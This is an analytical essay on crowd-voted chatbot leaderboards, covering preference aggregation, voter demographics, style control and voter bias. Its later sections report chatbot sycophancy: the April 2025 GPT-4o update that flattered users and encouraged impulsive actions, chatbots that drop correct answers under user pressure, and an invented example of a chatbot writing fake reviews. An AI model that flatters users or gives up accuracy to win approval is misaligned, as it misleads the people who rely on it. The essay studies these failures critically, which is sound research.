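Even if Arena collected everyone's full ranking, the rankings would not show how much each choice mattered to each person. Suppose ten people can use either of two chatbots, Oak and Pine. Compared with Pine, Oak gives seven of them 1 more unit of benefit each and the other three 5 fewer units each. If everyone votes for the chatbot that serves them better, Oak wins 70% of the votes, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 147 points. But moving all ten people from Pine to Oak would reduce total benefit by 8 units, because seven people would gain 7 units in total and three would lose 15.

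Everyone in this example judges their own interests perfectly, yet more votes would only make Oak's lead more certain. If the three had lost 2 units each instead of 5, the votes would have been the same, but total benefit would have risen by 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, even with unlimited votes, no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone.

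They give a more realistic case, in which a company asks customers what they want from its chatbot for college applicants. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for students from low-income families. After training on their votes, the chatbot mentions it less. This spares the majority a paragraph they didn't need, but some poorer students miss information about how to pay for college.

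An economist might object that benefits to different people have no common unit. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that science cannot test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. This is a good reason to distrust calculations that depend on small differences, but few people would need a precise unit to judge that a lost chance of college matters more than an unwanted paragraph. Equal votes also avoid some risks of weighting votes by how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and if a leaderboard gave more weight to people who said they cared more, many would learn to exaggerate.

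The calculation so far also leaves out everyone who isn't using the chatbot. Suppose ten restaurant owners ask for glowing reviews to post under false names. Oak writes them and Pine refuses, so all ten owners vote for Oak. Each owner gains 1 unit, but the diners who trust that owner's reviews lose 2 units in total, so the overall benefit falls by 10 units. Weighting some voters more than others cannot correct this, because none of the people who lose have a vote.

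### Who votes on Arena?

Reliable figures on the age, income or education of Arena's voters are hard to find, and the public data don't identify the voters. LMArena's *Privacy Policy* lists country, postal code and age among the personal data it covers, so the company may be able to describe at least its registered users.

More votes reduce random error in LMArena's leaderboard, but they make it more representative only if they come from the kinds of people who were missing before. Yet LMArena has told visitors that more votes make the leaderboard more "reliable and representative". In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would defeat Franklin Roosevelt, who won by a landslide. The magazine drew its mailing list largely from telephone directories and car registrations, and Roosevelt's supporters were less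 likely to return the ballot.

Arena's openness is a better defence. LMArena argued that its changing crowd of users helps the site reflect diverse uses. Critics reply that people who choose to spend time comparing chatbots are unusual. Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, says the most popular leaderboards rely heavily on hobbyists. Scale is a competitor, but the subjects of the votes give its claim some support. Coding made up 19% of Arena's votes in 2024, according to Chiang and colleagues, and software and IT services now make up a third.

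### What happens when researchers know who is voting

Researchers can learn more about disagreements by recording who the voters are. In 2024 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, an early dataset that links people's ratings of chatbots to information about the raters. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, has since built HUMAINE, a leaderboard based on the same principle.

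*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports HUMAINE's results from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, whom Prolific recruited from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots, at least three in each conversation. They then said which was better overall and on four qualities, or called it a tie. Health was the most common subject, at 13% of conversations, and technology made up 8%. This mix is very different from Arena's, although the sites categorize subjects differently.

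Their statistical model is a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties and for differences between groups. The strength of chatbot *i* for a particular person is

θᵢ + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

where θᵢ is its general strength and each adjustment shows how much more or less the person's group likes it. The model keeps an adjustment small unless the votes clearly support a large one. For the overall ranking, Petrova and colleagues average the adjustments using each group's share of the census population. If people over 55 cast 10% of the votes but made up 30% of the population, their preferences would count three times as much as in a simple total.

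Participants' preferences differed most by age. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people, who ranked it first in both countries.

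Changes in rank can exaggerate disagreement, because many of the 28 chatbots had nearly equal scores and a small change in score could move a chatbot several places. But close scores affect all three comparisons, so they don't explain why age stands out. The study doesn't show whether older people wanted different things from a chatbot or just asked about different subjects.

Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have been similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations seldom test safety. Either way, people can have a clear favourite without having noticed any difference in trustworthiness, and making the sample representative does not change that.

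Scale's SEAL Showdown reaches more countries but a narrower range of people. Bloomberg Law's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that its contributors are unpaid but get free access to leading chatbots. As they use the site, it occasionally shows them two answers to compare. Scale verifies their identities and allows each person one account. In 2025 their median age was 31, 89% had a college degree, and only 7% were 55 or older, compared with more than a third of American adults. If Arena's visitors are similar, its ranking gives little weight to the age group whose preferences differed most from young people's in HUMAINE.

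Showdown publishes separate rankings by country, education, age and language, and has added profession. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 108,000 Showdown battles and found that knowing a voter's profession helped predict their votes, even after accounting for topic. The paper's figures imply that adding profession raised the probability the statistical model gave to a typical vote by only about 0.2%. With so many battles, even an effect this small can be statistically significant.

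The effect may matter more for particular tasks. In 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers favoured Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more than other people did. Engineers may have different tastes, or they may ask for different things, since they ask more about running large systems and other people ask more about spreadsheets. They are also better at spotting bad code. If that explains the difference, a beginner who wants a working program would do better to follow the engineers' ranking than the beginners', even though it represents beginners' tastes less well.

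### Would several rankings be better than one?

The obvious response to disagreement is to publish more than one leaderboard. By 2024, Arena had more than ten categories, including coding, mathematics and languages other than English, so someone who wants a chatbot for coding doesn't have to rely on the overall score. Separate rankings for each group can also reveal conflicts that an average hides. If the college chatbot's developer had looked at low-income students separately, it would have seen that they wanted to hear about the Pell Grant.

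But smaller groups produce less certain rankings. With a tenth of its votes, Gemini 4 Carbon's margin of error would grow from 10 points to about 32, more than the gap between first and tenth place. Somebody also has to choose the groups, and people belong to many at once, so a ranking for British people over 55 would still average the votes of retired nurses and retired engineers.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for a small set of rankings that together describe most voters. They fitted 389 rankings to different combinations of language and task, using 89,193 decided votes and 19,375 ties from Arena across 52 chatbots and 116 languages. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the chatbot that won at least a chosen probability of winning, such as 65%. At the threshold they highlight, the single overall ranking covered 21% of votes,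 while five of the specialized rankings together covered more than 96%.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it, and the test used the same votes that had produced the rankings. Five random rankings that made confident predictions would each be right about half the time, so at least one would be right for about 97% of votes.

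The paper also reports that 72% of decided votes cancel out, because someone else made the opposite choice between the same two chatbots. Voters don't have to want different things for this to happen. People with identical tastes who sometimes choose by chance could split 64–36 between two chatbots, and 72% of their votes would then cancel out. The top 50 chatbots are also further apart than the paper suggests. It equates a 50-point gap with a 53% chance that the higher-rated chatbot wins, but on Arena's scale the chance is 57%.

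Moondra and colleagues' results on language are more persuasive. Grok 4 ranked among the top five of the 52 chatbots overall but last in a group of languages that includes Arabic and Hausa. Some of the differences are probably noise, since the researchers fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes. Still, a chatbot can easily write better English than Hausa, and a Hausa speaker gains little from knowing how much English speakers like it.

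In 2025, Evan Frick and colleagues built Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which Haghtalab and colleagues describe as using Arena votes to estimate a separate ranking for each prompt. This helps when people disagree because they ask different things, but it helps less with the woman with the loan and her neighbour, who might type the same question and want different answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose measuring the disagreement. Their method estimates a range of scores for each answer rather than one score, and a wide range suggests that a hidden difference is affecting people's choices. They tested it on a dataset in which people had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When the researchers combined the two sets without labeling them, the share of variation that the answers could explain fell to 53%, from 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness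 alone. A leaderboard could use a similar measure to warn readers when a score hides disagreement. The measure still couldn't distinguish Haghtalab and colleagues' two populations, because it uses the same pairwise results.

### When an average is good enough

An average can be useful even when people disagree. In HUMAINE, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 96% probability of being the best chatbot overall after census weighting. Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* (2025), an account of the project's first results, reported that differences between groups were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. Someone choosing a chatbot for a mixed group could have used that result without knowing much about its members.

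There is also some evidence that voters agree more about knowledge than about style. In a draft paper, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, the economist Caoui (2025) used Arena votes to estimate what people value in an answer. Voters differed mainly over length, tone, formatting and the like, but on every kind of prompt they tended to prefer chatbots that did well on tests of knowledge. High scores on coding tests, by contrast, were associated with more votes on coding and mathematics prompts but fewer on writing and casual conversation.

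Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even when people disagree, the fitted ranking matches the order of average benefit if individual tastes vary independently and in the same way around each option's average. Random differences between people might come close to meeting this condition, but the Pell Grant case does not, because the information matters a great deal to one group and very little to the other.

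Averages work best when voters want the same thing and are unsure which option provides it. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority of such voters can be much more reliable than any one of them. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time. But if a persuasive mistake reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time.

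## Do voters reward correct answers or well-presented ones?

Condorcet's result supports a leaderboard only if each voter is more likely than not to pick the better answer. The woman with the loan may not be, because she can't quickly check answer B's recommendation.

### When experts judged the same battles

Chiang and colleagues tested Arena's votes in early 2024, when the site had about 240,000 of them. They drew 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo, the top chatbot at the time, and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, serving as the experts, judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

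The table shows how often the judges agreed. The figures in brackets are a rough estimate, ignoring ties, of how often they would have agreed if each had picked GPT-4-Turbo at their usual rate without looking at the answers.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters and expert 1 | Voters and expert 2 | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% (75%) | 77.8% (73%) | 89.8% (79%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% (67%) | 83.1% (71%) | 79.4% (76%) |

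Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. The agreement is less impressive in light of the figures in brackets, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles whoever was judging. In battles against Llama-2-13B, voters agreed with the experts about as often as they would have by chance. In battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo, they agreed with the experts clearly more often than chance, and with the second expert more often than the first expert did. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mainly on prompts that had no single right answer.

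The overall result was more accurate than the individual votes. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81% of battles, and the experts preferred it in 89% and 87%. On Arena's scale, the votes imply a lead of about 250 points and the experts' judgments a lead of 330 to 370. Random mistakes shrink the gaps between chatbots but don't change their order. However, this was an easy test, since today's leading chatbots are much closer together than these two.

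More recent votes also carry some information about ability. The French government runs Compar:IA, a voting site with battles much like Arena's. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compared the site's ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure based on tests that involve no voting. Across 38 chatbots, the rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship.

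Voters' mistakes do more damage when they consistently favour one kind of chatbot, because more votes then make the wrong ranking look more certain. Answer length is a likely source of such bias. On SEAL Showdown, Scale AI found that an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than its rival, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot, then asked people at a conference and online to compare the chatbots. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. The chatbot that scored best on a mathematics competition ranked eighth of ten with voters, though few people ask chatbots competition problems.

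### How style control works

Arena introduced style control in August 2024 to separate how an answer looks from what it says. The method adds a term for each visible feature to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds(A beats B) = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z's measure how much the answers differ in length, lists, headers and bold text. For length, the starting point is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

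Dividing by the total gives 20 extra tokens a lot of weight when the other answer has 20 tokens and almost none when it has 500. Arena then rescales each difference so that 1 equals one standard deviation, a fairly typical gap. Each coefficient γ measures how strongly its feature is associated with winning. The program estimates the coefficients and the strengths together from the votes.

Style control can separate the effect of length from a chatbot's other strengths because the same chatbot doesn't always write the longer answer. Suppose Ash beats Birch 60% of the time when their answers are equally long. With Arena's 2024 coefficient for length, 0.249, Ash would win 66% of battles when its answer was one standard deviation longer and 54% when it was one standard deviation shorter. If Ash's answer were nearly always longer by that amount, the uncorrected leaderboard would show a lead of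 about 114 points. Style control would reduce the lead to about 70 points by removing the effect of length.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gave the other coefficients as 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One standard deviation of extra length was therefore worth about 43 Arena points, and one standard deviation of extra bold text about 3. When LMSYS left length out, the three formatting coefficients roughly doubled or tripled, because heavily formatted answers tend to be long.

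Some well-known chatbots moved a long way:

| Chatbot | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Arena has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues. These scores estimate how often one chatbot would beat another if their answers were similar in style.

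In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the style features under study, using an AI model to label each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Most of that advantage disappeared once the regression accounted for length, formatting and which chatbot was answering, and the coefficient for emoji was close to zero. In the adjusted ranking, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

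Scale's report on SEAL Showdown found that voters favoured longer answers, more formatting and, surprisingly, answers that took longer to load. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. Adjusting for formatting moved OpenAI's o3, which often sent plain text, from ninth to fifth. Adjusting for loading time moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before it replies from second to seventh. The report gives the direction of its style coefficients but not their numerical values.

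Scale AI suggests that people see a slow response as a sign of careful thought. Some slow answers may also have been better. In battles between versions of Claude with and without extended reasoning, the slower versions won more often on difficult prompts but had no clear advantage on easier ones.

### Does the correction make the ranking more accurate?

A longer answer can win because it is more thorough or only because it looks that way. Headings can help a reader find the step they need, but they can also impress a reader who has learned nothing. The regression gives the same coefficient whether a feature helps readers or only impresses them. If the table in answer B helps the woman compare her two options, subtracting its effect makes the ranking a worse guide to her interests.

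If formatting mostly misled voters, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with the French votes. The ranking's correlation with the Epoch index fell from 0.72 to 0.70 after they adjusted for formatting, and to 0.64 after they also adjusted for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests they used. The differences were small enough to be chance, so the study doesn't show that the adjustment did harm, but it found no sign of the expected improvement.

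On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The test does not cover these large changes, because neither chatbot was among the 38 that the researchers could match with the index. Many people would find the corrected order more believable, but they would be relying on what they already thought of the two chatbots.

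*RSI Arena* describes a chatbot whose longer answers probably did better because they contained more useful information. After the first round of voting, each AI agent received the votes on its chatbot and had three days to improve it. This chatbot's typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled score rose from 207 points below a reference chatbot to 35 below. A 61-token answer must often leave out something useful. However, Huang, Wang and colleagues fitted the style correction to about a thousand votes, and it may not have fully removed the effect of such a large change in length.

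Using one coefficient for every kind of prompt is also crude, because opposite effects can cancel out. In the French data, code blocks were associated with more wins on coding prompts and fewer on writing prompts, so the average association was close to zero. Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when chatbots searched the web, and it went back to uncorrected scores on its web search leaderboard.

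The effect also varied with the length of the conversation. In battles that ended after one question, one standard deviation more bold text turned an otherwise even contest into a 54–46 win. In battles with two or more questions, the split was 51–49. People may stop noticing bold text as they read on, but those who ask a second question may also be different kinds of voters or have different kinds of problems.

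Measuring how much of this is bias would take an experiment in which researchers show voters the same content in randomly assigned formats and count how many more votes the prettier version wins. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of this kind. Such a trial would not show whether the prettier version was easier to use, so researchers would also need to test what readers understood.

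### The audit that disputed half the votes

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from Arena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of the disputed votes, the voter chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, even though the other answer pointed out the difference. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches, nearly twice the round pan's area of about 64.

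The example is damning, but the percentage is hard to interpret because Surge doesn't explain how it selected the 500 votes or who reviewed them, and it reports no independent check. Surge also has a commercial interest in the comparison. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* points out that public benchmarks help companies like Surge sell research, data and evaluation products, and that Surge's main alternative to Arena's crowd is expert raters.

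Surge disagreed with 52% of the votes in its sample. If every vote named a winner, a coin toss would have matched Surge's verdicts slightly more often than the voters did. This is hard to reconcile with Chiang and colleagues' results, or with the French ranking's correlation with ability. The sample may have been unusual. It may also have included ties and "both bad" votes, which would allow more ways to disagree and make a 52% rate less extreme. Even two careful experts disagreed on 10% to 20% of battles in 2024, when the chatbots they compared differed much more than today's leaders do.

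Surge also says voters skim for two seconds and click, but gives no timings. *RSI Arena* slipped in some battles where one answer was off-topic, and voters got 100 of 102 right in the first round. Many of those voters were at an AI conference, so they may have been more careful than Arena's voters. Voters can also notice that an answer is off-topic without checking its arithmetic.

### Why false confidence is harder to subtract

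Surge thinks the cake-pan answer won because it looked more confident. Style control can't remove the effect of confidence the way it removes the effect of length. A program can count words without understanding them, but whether confidence helps or harms the reader depends on whether the answer is correct.

Suppose two chatbots, Larch and Maple, always sound certain and write answers of the same length. Larch is right 90% of the time and Maple 70%. Voters who can't detect the errors will split evenly between them. Controlling for confidence in the regression wouldn't change this, because both sound equally certain.

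A third chatbot, Rowan, is as accurate as Maple but marks its uncertain answers as uncertain. If voters take that as weakness, Rowan will lose to Maple, even though Rowan's answers are safer to rely on. Adding a term for confidence could return some points to Rowan, but it would do the same for a chatbot that hedged about everything, including facts it reliably gets right. To penalize only false confidence, the program would need data on which claims were false. Anyone with that data could score the chatbots' accuracy directly, without the votes.

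An experiment suggests that presentation can outweigh correctness. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and AI judges answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Readers can see at once that an answer is short or badly written, but they can't spot a false date unless they know the right one or look it up.

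### Does it help if voters can check?

Voters can easily spot some errors, such as a program that won't run or a limerick that doesn't rhyme. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* put coding at 26% of prompts in mid-2025, creative writing at 12% and mathematics at 7%, with some overlap. On many other questions, such as those about law or medicine, voters rely on the chatbot itself for the facts they would need to judge its answer.

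The evidence that voters do better on checkable questions is indirect. In Caoui's analysis, chatbots that did well on coding tests gained votes only on coding and mathematics prompts. We'd expect that if some voters tried the code, or at least recognized good code. But those chatbots may instead have written more convincing explanations.

Voters can find it hard to judge answers when they depend on the chatbot for the information. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, the software engineer Goedecke describes asking about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India and getting two long, detailed answers that broadly agreed but stressed different motives. Goedecke had no idea which was better. A voter in that position can abstain or call a tie, but one who picks a winner has little to go on except presentation.

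If that were the general pattern, presentation should matter most where checking is hardest. The French votes fit this only in part. The table shows how often the answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win an otherwise even battle, before any adjustment for length:

| Subject or task | Win rate with more bold text |
|---|---|
| Politics and government | 62% |
| Law and justice | 59% |
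| Health and medicine | 58% |
| Writing code | 56% |
| Business, economics and finance | 54% |
| Education | 53% |

Law and health are near the top, as expected. But business and finance are near the bottom, even though pension questions are no easier to check than contract questions. Bold text was also associated with more wins even on code. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading much into the order because some groups are small. They also sorted tasks with simple keyword rules that nobody had validated on this data.

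None of these studies recorded whether voters checked anything. The voter with the cake pans could have checked with a minute's arithmetic, but chose the wrong answer. Goedecke argues that people behave differently when they have a job to finish. Someone comparing chatbots out of curiosity may never run the code, but someone fixing a bug soon finds out which answer works.

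## Do voters reward chatbots that agree with them and flatter them?

Arena will reward sycophancy if voters favour whichever chatbot gives them the answer they want. For example, someone who asks whether they were right to skip their brother's wedding probably already has a preferred answer, and they may never find out whether the chatbot's answer was right.

Suppose the woman with the loan already wants to pay it off. Answer B is what she hoped to hear, while the question in answer A leaves open the possibility that she is wrong. She can't easily check B's advice, so she may vote for it because she enjoyed reading it. She may also take the agreement as a sign of competence, which is reasonable only if she has good grounds for her opinion.

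When voters favor agreeable answers, a company that trains its next model on their votes makes such answers more likely. So does a company that tests several versions and releases the one voters like best, even if nobody there wants the chatbot to flatter users.

A chatbot is often right to agree with a user. If a user wants to pay off a loan with a 12% interest rate, she probably should, and a chatbot that argued with her would be worse than one that agreed. To show that voters reward sycophancy, researchers therefore have to find out whether the user was right, not just whether voters preferred the answer that agreed with her.

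And because Arena's scores reflect only differences between chatbots, sycophancy changes the ranking only if some chatbots are more sycophantic than others.

### How much did early voters favour agreement?

Much of the concern about human votes goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset made for the AI company Anthropic. Crowd workers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how much each feature helped an answer get picked.

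Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of whether an answer would win, though not always the best. The effects were modest, and no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. For each prompt, five crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that argued persuasively for it. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

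These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so an answer that endorsed one did not give them the pleasure of hearing that they were right. The experiment tests only what happens when voters can't check an answer. People who believed the misconceptions might well have done worse.

Occasional mistakes of this kind matter more when a developer uses people's preferences to select answers. Sharma and colleagues had a chatbot write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic answers to each misconception, though a few corrected the user anyway. They then had a preference model pick the best answer. A preference model is a program that learns from past choices to predict which answer people will prefer. For the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always chose a truthful answer when there was one. Selecting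 with the preference model reduced sycophancy compared with not selecting at all, but by much less than the ideal judge did.

### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was so sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it happened.

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers. Then the model writes its own answers, and reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal,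 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with other people's. In these trials it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and how much people use the model. The results were positive, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, despite the testers' doubts.

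The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later promised to block releases over problems like this even when users' ratings are good.

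This is the clearest real case of users' approval favoring a worse chatbot, and it involved side-by-side choices like Arena's. We can't tell how much those choices contributed to the damage, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish the results of each measure. Thumbs-up ratings also differ from Arena's battles, because the user sees only one answer.

### Are votes the main source?

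If training on people's choices were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic during that stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and took the user's side in personal matters.

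The models were already about as sycophantic before preference training as at the end. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It lowered sycophancy in some of the others. For example, SmolLM3 gave up correct answers 53% of the time before preference training and 48% afterwards.

That is good evidence that votes don't cause most of the sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training on a crowd's votes, because developers often have an AI model, rather than people, choose between the answers at this stage. Human preferences may also have contributed indirectly, because developers often use existing chatbots to write the examples for the earlier stage, and those chatbots may have learned sycophancy from people's choices.

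AI judges can introduce sycophancy even without voters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked an AI model to write marking schemes for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request didn't mention agreement, but the scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users' factual errors. A small model trained to score well on 20 such schemes went along with claims it should have challenged 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the schemes rewarded the opposite qualities. The researchers chose these qualities because they were likely to cause problems, so typical effects are probably smaller.

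If developers have been steadily training chatbots towards flattery, newer chatbots should also be more sycophantic than older ones. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used an AI model to rate conversations with various chatbots for flattery and agreement, and found no substantial upward trend in either rating over time. The pressure from users' approval may be weak, or developers may have been working against it, as OpenAI did after April 2025.

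### When people ask who was right

Flattery seems most likely to work when people ask about a quarrel, because they care who was right and nobody can look up the answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on quarrels. *Science* published a longer version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) with a third experiment and a total of 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

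In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, forum users had judged that the writer was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had replied that the writer was not. Each participant read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or one that agreed with the forum users. Half the replies were warm and informal, and half were neutral in tone. In the experiment added for *Science*, the researchers gave 801 people the neutral replies but told some of them that a person had written the reply.

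In the live experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of them, and as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable for the rest.

Participants then rated the reply and their own behaviour on seven-point scales. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who got the sycophantic version and people who got the critical one.

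| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | +62% | −28% | +9% |
| Imagined dispute, with a stated human or AI author | +43% | −21% | about +15% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% | +9% |

The measure of willingness to repair combined apologising, doing something to improve the situation, and changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who got the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic one. In both 2025 experiments, participants said they were 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic version. A warmer tone made no significant difference to whether participants thought they were right or wanted to make up.

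The sycophantic version's 9% higher rating in the live experiment was a difference of 0.46 points on the seven-point scale. From the reported margin of error, we can estimate that if we picked one random user of each version, the user of the sycophantic version would have given the higher rating about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. If Arena votes split the same way, the sycophantic version would lead by around 60 points. But a chatbot would get the whole lead only if every battle was about a quarrel, it always took the user's side, and its opponent always took the other side.

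The experiments also compared two extremes, with no neutral version, partly because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as support. So the ratings can't separate a liking for flattery from a dislike of condemnation. This matters most in the live experiment, where the critical chatbot was told to find fault with everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong. Some people were probably right to give it low marks. The imagined disputes are better evidence that approval and interests conflict, because an outside group had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and readers still gave higher marks to the reply that excused the writer.

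### Do people like flattery or just dislike criticism?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added the missing comparison with an ordinary chatbot. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The baseline had no special instructions. They instructed the objective persona to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully where appropriate. The mildly sycophantic persona looked for reasons to support the user and criticised only gently, and the strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy.

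All four personas answered between 53% and 54% of ordinary test questions correctly, but they differed greatly when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The researchers then recruited 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the personas and rate it on five-point scales. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day working week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics.

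| Persona | Correct answers under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The persona that best resisted pressure was the least liked, and people trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. A developer who cared only about these ratings would have a reason not to release it.

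But neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline, an ordinary chatbot, on respect, satisfaction or trust, even though the stronger one gave in under pressure. The baseline was already fairly agreeable. On one set of questions, it sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective persona and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one. Users may want some agreement but gain nothing from more. The baseline also scored 4.41 out of 5 on satisfaction, which left little room for improvement, and the study could have missed a small preference because it had only about 50 people per persona.

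In the second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the personas and revised their drafts. People with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality when graded by an AI. The margins of error rule out a difference from the baseline of more than about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, so sycophantic feedback can't have done much harm here. The emails were simple complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, though, and flattery might do more harm to a business plan.

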